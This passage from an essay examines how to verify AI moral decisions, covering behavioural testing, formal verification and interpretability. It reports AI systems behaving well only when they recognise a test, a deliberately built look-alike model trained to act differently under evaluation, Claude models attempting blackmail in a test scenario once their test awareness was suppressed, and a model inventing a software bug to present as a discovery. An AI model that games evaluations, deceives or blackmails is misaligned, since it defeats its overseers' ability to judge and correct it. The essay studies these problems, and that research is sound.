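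Morally, these simulators are much less worrying than Robot B. A machine that calculated what an excellent nurse would do and did it would refuse dangerous doses and give safe ones, regardless of price. The patient would be well cared for because the calculation responds to the same facts the nurse would, though a philosopher might deny that the machine acts for her reasons. Robot B responds to a different fact, and a test can exploit that difference.

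### Watching and intervening

If Robot A refuses dangerous doses and Robot B refuses expensive ones, there are four possible situations.

| | Cheap dose | Expensive dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe dose** | Both give it | A gives it, B refuses |
| **Dangerous dose** | A refuses, B gives it | Both refuse |

A judge who only watches has to wait for these situations to arise. On a ward where stronger doses cost more and also carry more risk, the dose in question on nearly every night will be either safe and cheap or dangerous and expensive. The robots behave the same way in both cases, so ten years of records from that ward, covering thousands of decisions, would give almost no information about which robot was which.

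An experimenter can create the other two situations. She tosses a coin before each request, and the robot's screen shows a high price for heads and a low one for tails. The coin toss is unrelated to the patient's illness or the time of night, so if refusals are much more common after heads, the displayed price must be affecting them. She can vary the recorded risk in the same way, as long as someone stops the robot from giving a dangerous dose. Because psychologists had planted the word pairs themselves, they could likewise show that the pairs influenced people's answers.

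The four situations distinguish Robot A from Robot B, but other machines would also pass. Suppose Robot C refuses any dose that an inquiry could later blame on it. Inquiries mostly follow dangerous doses, so Robot C behaves like Robot A whatever the price. To tell Robot C from Robot A, the experimenter has to think of blame as a possible influence and arrange a night when a dangerous dose would leave no record.

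An experimenter can't test every situation. If twenty factors can each be present or absent, changing one at a time takes 21 trials, including the starting case. Those trials would miss a robot that cuts corners only when a dose is expensive and no relative is at the bedside. Testing every combination takes 2²⁰ trials, more than a million. Such experiments can reject an explanation someone has thought of, but they can't show that the remaining one is correct.

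Even a successful intervention may not settle why a factor matters. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when the grid has guardrails but otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 runs each on grids with guardrails, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When only half the grids had guardrails, the failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent.

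Removing the rails separated two agents that had looked identical. But Santos-Grueiro also describes a third agent, which doesn't seek shortcuts and can't find its way without the rails, so it would fail too. A hospital would want to know which of the two failing agents it had, because the second has the wrong aim and the third needs better training. Further experiments might help tell them apart, for instance on grids where the shortcut saves no time.

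### Finding a fault and ruling one out

If a robot refuses to give a safe dose whenever the price rises, that is enough to show that it cares about money. One clear example like this can reveal a fault, but no number of nights of good behaviour can rule one out, because that would require checking every possible case.

Engineers usually settle for a limit on how often a fault can occur. Suppose a robot gets through 1,000 tests without a failure. If it fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5 per cent:

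(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The failure rate is therefore below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that a robot with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, not that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being that low.

Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does the same calculation in reverse. If a fault appears in one test in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and about 4,600 for a 99 per cent chance. An evaluator who ran only 1,000 tests would miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

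A limit of 0.3 per cent is not very reassuring for a robot that hands out medicine. If a hospital's robots make 10,000 decisions a day, 30 of them could be bad without exceeding the limit. The limit also doesn't cover the robots' reasons for what they do. Robot B would stay below 0.3 per cent on any ward where safe doses are expensive less than three times in 1,000.

The calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the nights the robot will work and one result does not affect the next. Someone must also notice every failure, and the robot must stay the same after the tests.

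Above all, the robot must behave in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, and on every real night, it fails with probability *q*. A randomly chosen test now reveals a failure only if the robot doesn't recognise it and then fails, which has a probability of 0.01 × *q*. The sum becomes

(1 − 0.01*q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

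0.01*q* ≈ 0.003

*q* ≈ 0.30

The same clean record is now compatible with failure on up to 30 per cent of real nights. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests gave the hospital any information, and it doesn't know which ones. If it knew that exactly ten had gone unrecognised, the limit would be slightly lower, at 26 per cent.

| Tests the robot recognises | Informative tests, on average | Limit on failures in use |
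|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 1 | No limit |

In the last row, a robot that failed on every real night would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. More tests would help, but slowly. A hospital whose robot recognised 99 per cent of its tests would need 100,000 tests to bring the limit back to 0.3 per cent.

These figures assume that the robot never mistakes a real night for a test. If it did so half the time, and behaved well on those nights, its limit in the third row would fall from 30 to 15 per cent. The figures also assume that the robot is equally likely to recognise a test however tempting the night is. In practice, the most tempting nights may be the hardest to stage convincingly. The hospital's few informative tests, those the robot doesn't recognise, would then be the ones with little temptation.

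No current model is known to match the 99 per cent case. Claude Opus 4 did not, because it sometimes treated Anthropic's blackmail scenario as real and sometimes blackmailed the executive after calling the scenario a test. The result of the calculation depends heavily on a number that evaluators rarely know.

### Two proofs and their assumptions

Both Santos-Grueiro and Vishal Srivastava have tried to prove in general what behavioural tests cannot reveal. Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

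1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on signs that they are in a test.
3. Two of these systems behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no test confined to those situations can tell the two systems apart.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two systems behave identically wherever anyone looks, observation can't distinguish them, even if neither can recognise a test. The theorem is a precise version of the argument that different processes can produce the same behaviour. It doesn't establish how likely such look-alikes are, or whether ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro is clear that the result is conditional and that behavioural tests remain useful.

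To show that a look-alike can exist, he built one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. He trained it to print "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was in use. On new questions with the original instructions, it printed the label it was trained to print every time. An evaluator who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen it refuse every time.

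Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. Over 2,880 trials, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent and no valid label in two thirds. Of the 960 valid labels it gave, 959 were "refuse". He takes this as a further reason to distrust behavioural evidence, since good results under one wording did not carry over to another. But it also shows that this look-alike was fragile, since anyone who had rephrased the instructions would have discovered within minutes that something was wrong.

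A more encouraging result of his is that the less able a system is to tell whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. Suppose tests and real nights are equally common, and the robot's best guess about which it is in is right 55 per cent of the time. Its rate of refusing doses, or of doing anything else, can then differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. Evaluators can lower this limit by making tests more realistic, but 10 points is still far more than 0.3 per cent.

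Vishal Srivastava measures how wrong an evaluator's estimate can be. He considers a system that behaves exactly like a safe one except when a trigger is present, and the trigger is rare in tests but common in use. His example is a self-driving car whose test routes hardly ever include snow, but whose owner drives in snow on almost every trip. The car need not recognise tests or hide anything for the estimate to be wrong.

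For an evaluator who draws test cases at random, he proves that the average error in the worst case is at least

(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is how often the trigger appears in tests, δ is how often it appears in use, *L* is the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of tests. Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of all real nights, and always leads to a harmful decision. After 1,000 tests, any method of estimating the rate of harm can still be wrong by about 11 percentage points on average.

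This depends on the evaluator having no access to real use and no idea what the trigger might be. An evaluator who suspected snow, for example, could drive north to test for it. Srivastava therefore also considers evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results, but the limit he proves for them is far smaller. With the same figures, it is about 0.002 percentage points, because in that proof the trigger is no more common in use than in tests, so patients would rarely meet a fault that these evaluators can't find.

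He gets a large gap against a clever questioner only by adding cryptography. Someone in the outside world has a key, kept secret from the evaluator, and uses it to create inputs that set off the harmful behaviour. A hospital that distrusts its supplier should take this seriously as a model of sabotage. The model fits Robot B poorly, because Robot B's trigger is printed openly on the price list.

The two proofs leave open the possibility that behavioural testing works on an ordinary ward, but they show that a pass supports a conclusion about real use only if there is further reason to think the tests covered what matters in that use. Reviewing the robot's real decisions after it starts work can supply part of that reason, but by then patients have already been exposed to the risk.

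### Training on the evidence

The calculations so far treat good behaviour as a sample of what a robot would do anyway. Language model developers also train their models to behave well, often by rewarding the same kind of behaviour that evaluators later count as evidence.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a version of this the gaming problem in their writing on whether machines can feel. If an injured animal nurses its wound, that is some evidence of pain, because the animal has not learnt the behaviour from descriptions of pain. A language model has learnt from many such descriptions, so it can produce similar ones whether or not it feels anything, and without intending to deceive anyone.

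The same thing can happen with signs of moral competence. Suppose that 90 per cent of competent agents mention the patient's wishes without prompting, and only 10 per cent of incompetent ones do. If a hospital starts with no idea which kind of robot it has, hearing the robot mention them should raise its confidence from 50 to 90 per cent:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose developers reward every robot for mentioning the patient's wishes, until 90 per cent of the incompetent ones do it too. The sum becomes

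0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5

and the remark tells the hospital nothing. It has not become evidence against the robot either. Some robots may have learnt to care about what patients want, and others only to bring it up.

People also learn moral behaviour from praise and blame, and a child may learn to say sorry long before she means it. But because we were children ourselves, we know roughly how a child comes to mean it.

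Training can also make the behaviour more reliable, which a hospital should welcome. The problem is using the same cases to train its robots and to approve them. Haas and colleagues' remedy was to ask questions that are new to the model, but when a model has learnt from so much human writing, an examiner may not be able to tell which questions are new.

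## Verifying moral decisions by design

An examiner who can't tell which questions are new to a machine can examine the machine's design instead. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) ask for a system that represents its norms explicitly and decides by steps that people can read, so that engineers can verify it.

Verifying a ward robot's decisions by design means separating jobs that a trained network might do all at once. The robot reads the chart and the patient's face (perception), predicts the outcome of each possible act (assessment), picks one (choice) and moves its arm (execution). Each stage leaves a record, and the hospital judges all the stages together. A robot that took the dose from another patient's chart would therefore fail even if the dose happened to be right.

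### What a verifier inspects

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes an elder-care robot whose patient can hardly move and wakes in excruciating pain. The patient asks for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless in this case. But the robot has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, and the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly.

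A verifier would start by checking which options the robot can represent. If its program contains only "give the drug" and "wait", it will never knock on a neighbour's door to borrow a phone, however well it ranks those two options.

The verifier would then read the norms that rank the options. Scheutz shows why engineers can't supply these norms by patching an ordinary robot. If they add a list of forbidden acts, the robot may do nothing, which can be worse. If they also forbid doing nothing, it will sometimes have no permitted option. If they then let it choose whatever scores highest on its usual measure of benefits and drawbacks, it may leave a badly injured person waiting for help because carrying them would use too much energy. He concludes that robots need explicit obligations and values that they can weigh against each other. People can read how a robot ranks these and object, for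 instance if it always puts consulting the supervisor before relieving pain.

To find out what the robot would have done if the facts had been different, the verifier changes the robot's beliefs and runs the decision again. For example, the robot might now believe that the connection works, that the drug has side effects, or that the pain is mild. The test doesn't require a patient to be in pain.

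Finally, the verifier needs to connect the choice to the act. A program may select five milligrams while a faulty pump delivers fifty. In slides for a workshop, the computer scientist Michael Fisher wrote that verifying a system's decision-making part shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try". Ordinary engineering tests have to check whether the pump delivers the selected dose, and the log has to record which decision led to each delivery.

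### Following every path

Fisher belonged to a group at Liverpool that did this for uncrewed aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that follows a given ethical policy. They showed that they could prove it chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

Model checking treats a program as moving between states. Each state includes the beliefs and intentions the program currently stores, and each step or outside event moves it to another state. A model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until there are no new states to visit. In each state it evaluates a requirement written in logic. If the requirement fails anywhere, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. If the requirement never fails, it holds for every run that the model allows,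 whereas a test covers only one run. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that a checker can also work through the possible runs of the actual program, not just a simplified description of it.

The group's programs are belief-desire-intention agents. They keep explicit records of their beliefs, their goals and what they are currently trying to do, so a requirement can refer to a belief as easily as to an action.

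Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe the prototype in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The agent normally uses plans that comply with the rules of the air. When it has none left, it gets new ones from a planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious concerns. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land.

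| Where to land | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent compares the most serious concerns first, so it rules out the field with people. The other two sites both put infrastructure at risk, but landing on the road endangers fewer other things, so the agent lands on the road.

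The researchers ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an aircraft approaches head-on and the right turn that the rules prescribe has failed. The agent can turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. Turning left breaks a rule of the air, returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks a collision and other dangers. The checker let the approaching aircraft appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. Whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

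This is a tiny problem, but no number of test flights could provide this kind of result. Within the model, the agent never chooses a worse plan over a better one in any sequence of events.

### The ward robots under the checker

The same method can distinguish Robot A from Robot B. Suppose both are programs of this kind, with beliefs about whether a dose is dangerous and whether it is expensive. Robot A has a rule to refuse dangerous doses, and Robot B has a rule to refuse expensive ones. Robot B also tracks which doses are dangerous so it can use this information in its excuses.

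An engineer begins by requiring that a robot refuse only doses it believes to be dangerous:

□(refuses → believes the dose is dangerous)

The box means "in every state the program can reach". The checker tries all four combinations of risk and price. Robot A passes. Robot B fails when the dose is safe but expensive, and the checker prints that case.

So far the checker has only made it unnecessary for the hospital to stage that night. But suppose the engineer sets it to assume that on this ward dangerous doses are always expensive and safe ones always cheap. Only two combinations remain, and Robot B now passes because it correctly believes that each dose it refuses is dangerous, even though that belief isn't why it refuses.

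The engineer therefore requires something stronger:

□(refuses → the overdose rule selected the refusal)

Robot B fails this requirement immediately, although on this ward it does only what Robot A would do. Robot C, which refuses in order to avoid blame, fails too. The engineer doesn't have to anticipate that motive, because the requirement names the only acceptable ground for refusing.

The result depends on where the record comes from. Robot B also tells the patient that it refused because of the risk of an overdose, and a checker that relied on that statement would pass the robot. The record must therefore come from the step that selects the act. In the Liverpool prototype, the agent's reasoning cycle stored which concerns the selected plan violated. Dennis and colleagues were not entirely happy with this, because beliefs added only for the checker could affect what the program does.

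### Verified but wrong

A machine can follow bad rules perfectly. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home from their own work that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They also programmed it with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. In the dark, people needed the lights on to find their way out. Turning them on would have meant using a bad effect to achieve a good one, so the home ruled out the evacuation.

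The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the principle's conditions, and they argue that many people asked to approve the rules would have missed the problem too. They therefore distinguish checking that a system implements its rules from checking that the rules are right. To check the rules themselves, they use scenarios with a clear answer, such as a fire, when the home should always evacuate, by day or night. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating such requirements into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them. This should help, because people can see that a house should evacuate in a fire much more easily than they can work out from its rules that it won't.

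Verifying a machine's moral decisions still requires somebody to know the right answer. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", in which some researchers compare a machine's choice with an ethicist's. Verification therefore doesn't remove the need to judge behaviour, or the disagreements about moral theory that the moral Turing test was meant to avoid.

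An apparent misprint in the Liverpool prototype paper shows how an agent could pass verification and still make the wrong choice. In the paper's example, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The agent controlling it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks hitting the occupied aircraft as the worst outcome, and the agent turns left. But the program printed in the paper reverses the ranks, making damage to the agent's own aircraft the worst outcome. An agent using the printed ranks would continue towards the occupied aircraft, and a checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

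The facts a system relies on can be wrong, as well as its rules. A ward robot that has the wrong patient's chart can follow a verified rule and give a fatal dose. In the prototype, researchers wrote the planner's options and their ethical labels by hand for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that other ethical reasoning systems also used very simple ways of establishing the facts, or had someone supply them. The builders of one system, designed to restrain autonomous weapons, acknowledged assuming that it could identify targets accurately despite the fog of war.

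The prototype also checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. If "do not harm people" is a single concern, a plan that might bruise someone counts the same as one that would probably kill them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), which discusses rules for a healthcare robot, argues that yes-or-no logic is too coarse for such decisions and uses rules that can apply to a greater or lesser degree. This suits pain and risk, but people then have to agree on the degrees as well as the rules.

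Another recent project shows how little a successful check can mean. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) sets out rules for systems that use people's financial data in mental health care. The researchers used Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, to check the rules. Z3 found that they could, but the example it produced was a system that neither collected nor used any data. Such a system avoids misusing data only in the way that a robot that never opens the drugs cupboard avoids giving a dangerous dose.

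The researchers recognised this and then described a violation of each rule, such as using data without valid consent. Z3 found every violation impossible under the rules. This result follows directly from what the rules prohibit, so it is a useful check that they are written as intended, but it doesn't show that any working software obeys them.

### Learning, control and scale

Verification requires only that people can inspect the norms a machine has learned. The machine can learn them in any way, including by imitation, which is largely how people learn social skills. GenEth, a system that Dennis and Fisher describe, learns from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. It turns these judgements into an explicit principle for comparing acts, and can cite that principle to explain a choice.

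Imitation alone would not solve the ward's problem. If dangerous doses are always expensive, a robot that watches nurses refuse them can't tell whether the nurses are avoiding the danger or the cost. It could copy them perfectly and still become Robot B. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticise relying on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from what they do. They argue that machines also need explicit norms if people are to reason with them about morality. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout a system's development, which could catch a badly learnt norm before the system acquired others.

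Critics may also call verification a fantasy of full control, but the control it gives is limited. The hospital learns what the robot will try to do given certain beliefs, and can refuse to use it if it finds that behaviour unacceptable. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) seems to support the critics, because it proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will always comply with a given set of duties, unless the duties are trivial. This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about one particular agent, and engineers can choose designs that a checker can handle.

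Scale is a bigger problem, because every additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of cases. The prototype took about 0.4 seconds per state. At that rate, a check of every combination of 20 facts would take about five days:

2²⁰ × 0.4 seconds ≈ 4.9 days

With 40 facts it would take about 14,000 years. These figures are too pessimistic because some of the time was probably spent starting up, computers have become faster, and good checkers can skip cases that make no difference. Even so, Dennis and colleagues left open how well their approach would scale.

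The usual remedy is to keep the decision-making part small. A robot's camera may pick up thousands of details, but the checker needs only those that the dosing rules mention. This works well if a few facts settle the matter. Stahl objected that nobody can list all the morally relevant facts in advance, and that a short list makes the proof easier by leaving most of them out.

The most appealing argument against verification comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. A hospital might reasonably ask why it should demand more from a robot that has done well in trials.

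One answer is that some language models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a tablet can't do. A developer may also have replaced the model by next year, whereas the tablet will be the same chemical. And the robot itself decides who should take aspirin, which is normally a doctor's decision. These differences matter less for a simple machine that never changes, can't detect a test and works under a doctor's supervision, so good trials might be enough for it.

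### Systems with no norms to read

The machines that can talk to patients and interpret a messy chart are trained networks, which contain no list of norms for a checker to read. Dennis and Fisher accept that formally verifying a system that learns its ethics entirely from data may be beyond current methods.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, concludes that demanding full transparency from language models is a mistake. He proposes ten criteria that focus on how a system functions, such as whether its behaviour agrees with widely accepted moral principles and whether it accepts correction. He even accepts "sound confabulation", meaning good reasons that the model composes after the fact. This is a practical standard for systems that people already use, but Robot B could meet much of it on a ward where dangerous doses are always expensive.

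Engineers can instead divide the work. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving the main decisions to components that reason with explicit symbols, so that people can verify them. A network could then read the chart and talk to the patient, while a small verified program decided about the drug. If a system learns how to apply its rules, *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) recommends checking its behaviour against those rules while it runs, because the results of learning are unpredictable.

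Brophy doubts that such combinations will work. He expects rigid rules to be ineffective at supervising a far more capable model, which might learn to appear compliant. That is a serious worry if the rules have to govern everything the model says, but less so if they only control the lock on the drugs cupboard, because keeping a lock shut doesn't require understanding the model.

However, the verified program depends on the network for its facts. Suppose the network has learnt to report a high risk of overdose whenever a dose is expensive. The program refuses the dose, and its record correctly shows that the overdose rule selected the refusal. The program meets both of the engineer's requirements, but the hospital again has a robot like Robot B, even though its rules have been proved sound. The checker can't detect this, because the price influenced the decision before the program received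 any facts. To verify the whole chain, the hospital would also have to find out how the network produced its report.

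## Measuring what happens inside trained models

Engineers can record every number that a ward robot's network computes as it reads a chart, which nobody can do with a nurse's brain. They then have to work out which numbers represent the price of a dose or the risk of an overdose, and which of those numbers led to the network's report.

### Reading, tracing and changing

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every word or part of a word, it has a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. The model computes its next word from the final version. Researchers often treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts, such as "overdose". The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept.

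The simplest tool for finding such a direction is a probe. An engineer could collect a thousand charts with dangerous doses and a thousand with safe ones, average the network's activations over each group, and subtract the safe average from the dangerous one to get the direction. If the activations for a new chart lie far enough along it, the probe classifies the dose as dangerous.

A probe can detect only the concepts its builder chose to look for. To find concepts that nobody has specified, researchers train a second network to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They can't simply study the model's own neurons, because most of these respond to several unrelated concepts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in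 2024. They labelled each feature by reading examples of the text that activated it.

They then traced how features activate one another on the way to an answer. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The trace also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas.

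Researchers trace these steps in a copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes this copy as a "replacement model" in which features substitute for some of the original components. The copy is imperfect, so a trace is only a hypothesis about the original model.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Only an intervention like this shows that a feature affects the answer, because a probe may find information that the model has but doesn't use.

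One of their examples is medical. They described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the prompt had not mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented. A hospital would want this sort of evidence about why its robot refused a dose, although this was a textbook case and the researchers warn against relying on such tools to decide whether to trust a model's medical answers.

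### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used two paths at once.

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
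3. The model combined the two results. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

The model's account was partly true, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the account left out the estimate of 92, which was half of what the researchers saw in the trace. The trace also showed no carrying, though traces are incomplete, so the model might have carried the 1 somewhere the researchers couldn't see.

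The last-digit feature also works when nobody has asked for a sum. It was active when the model predicted the publication year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, which required adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues think the gap arises because the model learnt to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add, but learnt to add in a different way. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same about people's explanations of their own choices. The model's explanation is a good justification of its answer, since the school method does show that 95 is correct, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got there.

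A planted cue can show that a model's explanation leaves something out. The addition case shows more, because the researchers could compare the explanation with the steps the model took. There was no obvious reason for the model to mislead anyone about a sum, so the mismatch looks more like confabulation than lying, if a model can be sincere at all.

### Reporting an inserted concept

The addition case leaves open whether models can sometimes report their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that conversation alone can't settle this, because a true report and a confabulation may read the same. His experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, therefore compared the model's reports with a known state. He recorded the activations that went with a concept, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation,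 and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The text didn't mention the concept, so the model couldn't work out the answer by reading.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Claude models noticed the injection and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and often added details that researchers couldn't verify. Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain this low rate, because Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injections moderately often and never reported one when there was none.

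In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large models that anyone can download. These models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A robot with this ability might correctly report that something unusual had influenced its refusal, but then make up what it was.

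Training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small DeepSeek model that learnt to detect injected concepts and correctly named "volcano", which had not come up in its training. The experimenters could mark each report right or wrong because they knew which concept they had injected. To train a robot to report why it refused a dose, however, a hospital would already need to know the reason.

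### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. Apart from a rescaling step, it calculates

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

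where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *J* is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 passages, so that it captured what the model tends to say in general and not only in one sentence. The highest-scoring words are the lens's reading.

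When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

The lens also shows steps that the model never writes down. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first, and the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

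They then split each concept's full representation into a small part that the lens can read and a much larger remainder, and swapped each part separately. In the first column of the table, a swap succeeded if the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers, while in the second, the matching answer had to become the most likely.

| What the researchers swapped | Reports changed | Two-step answers changed |
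|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the representation the lens can read | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the reporting experiment, the readable part typically made up 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's representation. The 28 per cent for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part. The model's reports about a concept therefore depend on a small share of its representation of that concept.

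Much of the model's other work doesn't use that share. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

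Another experiment shows that finding a concept inside a model doesn't establish that it affects the model's answer. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

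A habit of refusing expensive doses might work like the line breaks. If training had made the habit automatic, the price could influence every refusal without appearing in the lens, and the robot would have nothing to report. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their tool might miss a well-practised bad behaviour for this reason.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

Earlier experimenters edited a model's written reasoning to change whether it mentioned being tested. Intervening on activations can also affect suspicions of being tested that don't appear in the written reasoning.

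Gurnee and colleagues ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario 180 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six versions of the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But in 71 per cent of the runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty words and fragments of words, including "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7 per cent. Its clean record had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. Recognition was not the only reason it refused, since it still did so in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

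The 7 per cent does not estimate how the model would behave in real use, because the removed words may represent more than suspicion of a test. In another example from the same paper, "fake" appeared in the lens when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and present it as a discovery. In a third example, the word appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had made up. Removing "fake" might also make a model less able to recognise dishonesty, including its own.

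Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an earlier experiment of this kind. The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that features representing fake or suspicious content grew stronger during the model's training. Suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more.

Results from later models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with that recognition suppressed, it misbehaved less than two unaltered older models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only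 modest behavioral effects" so far.

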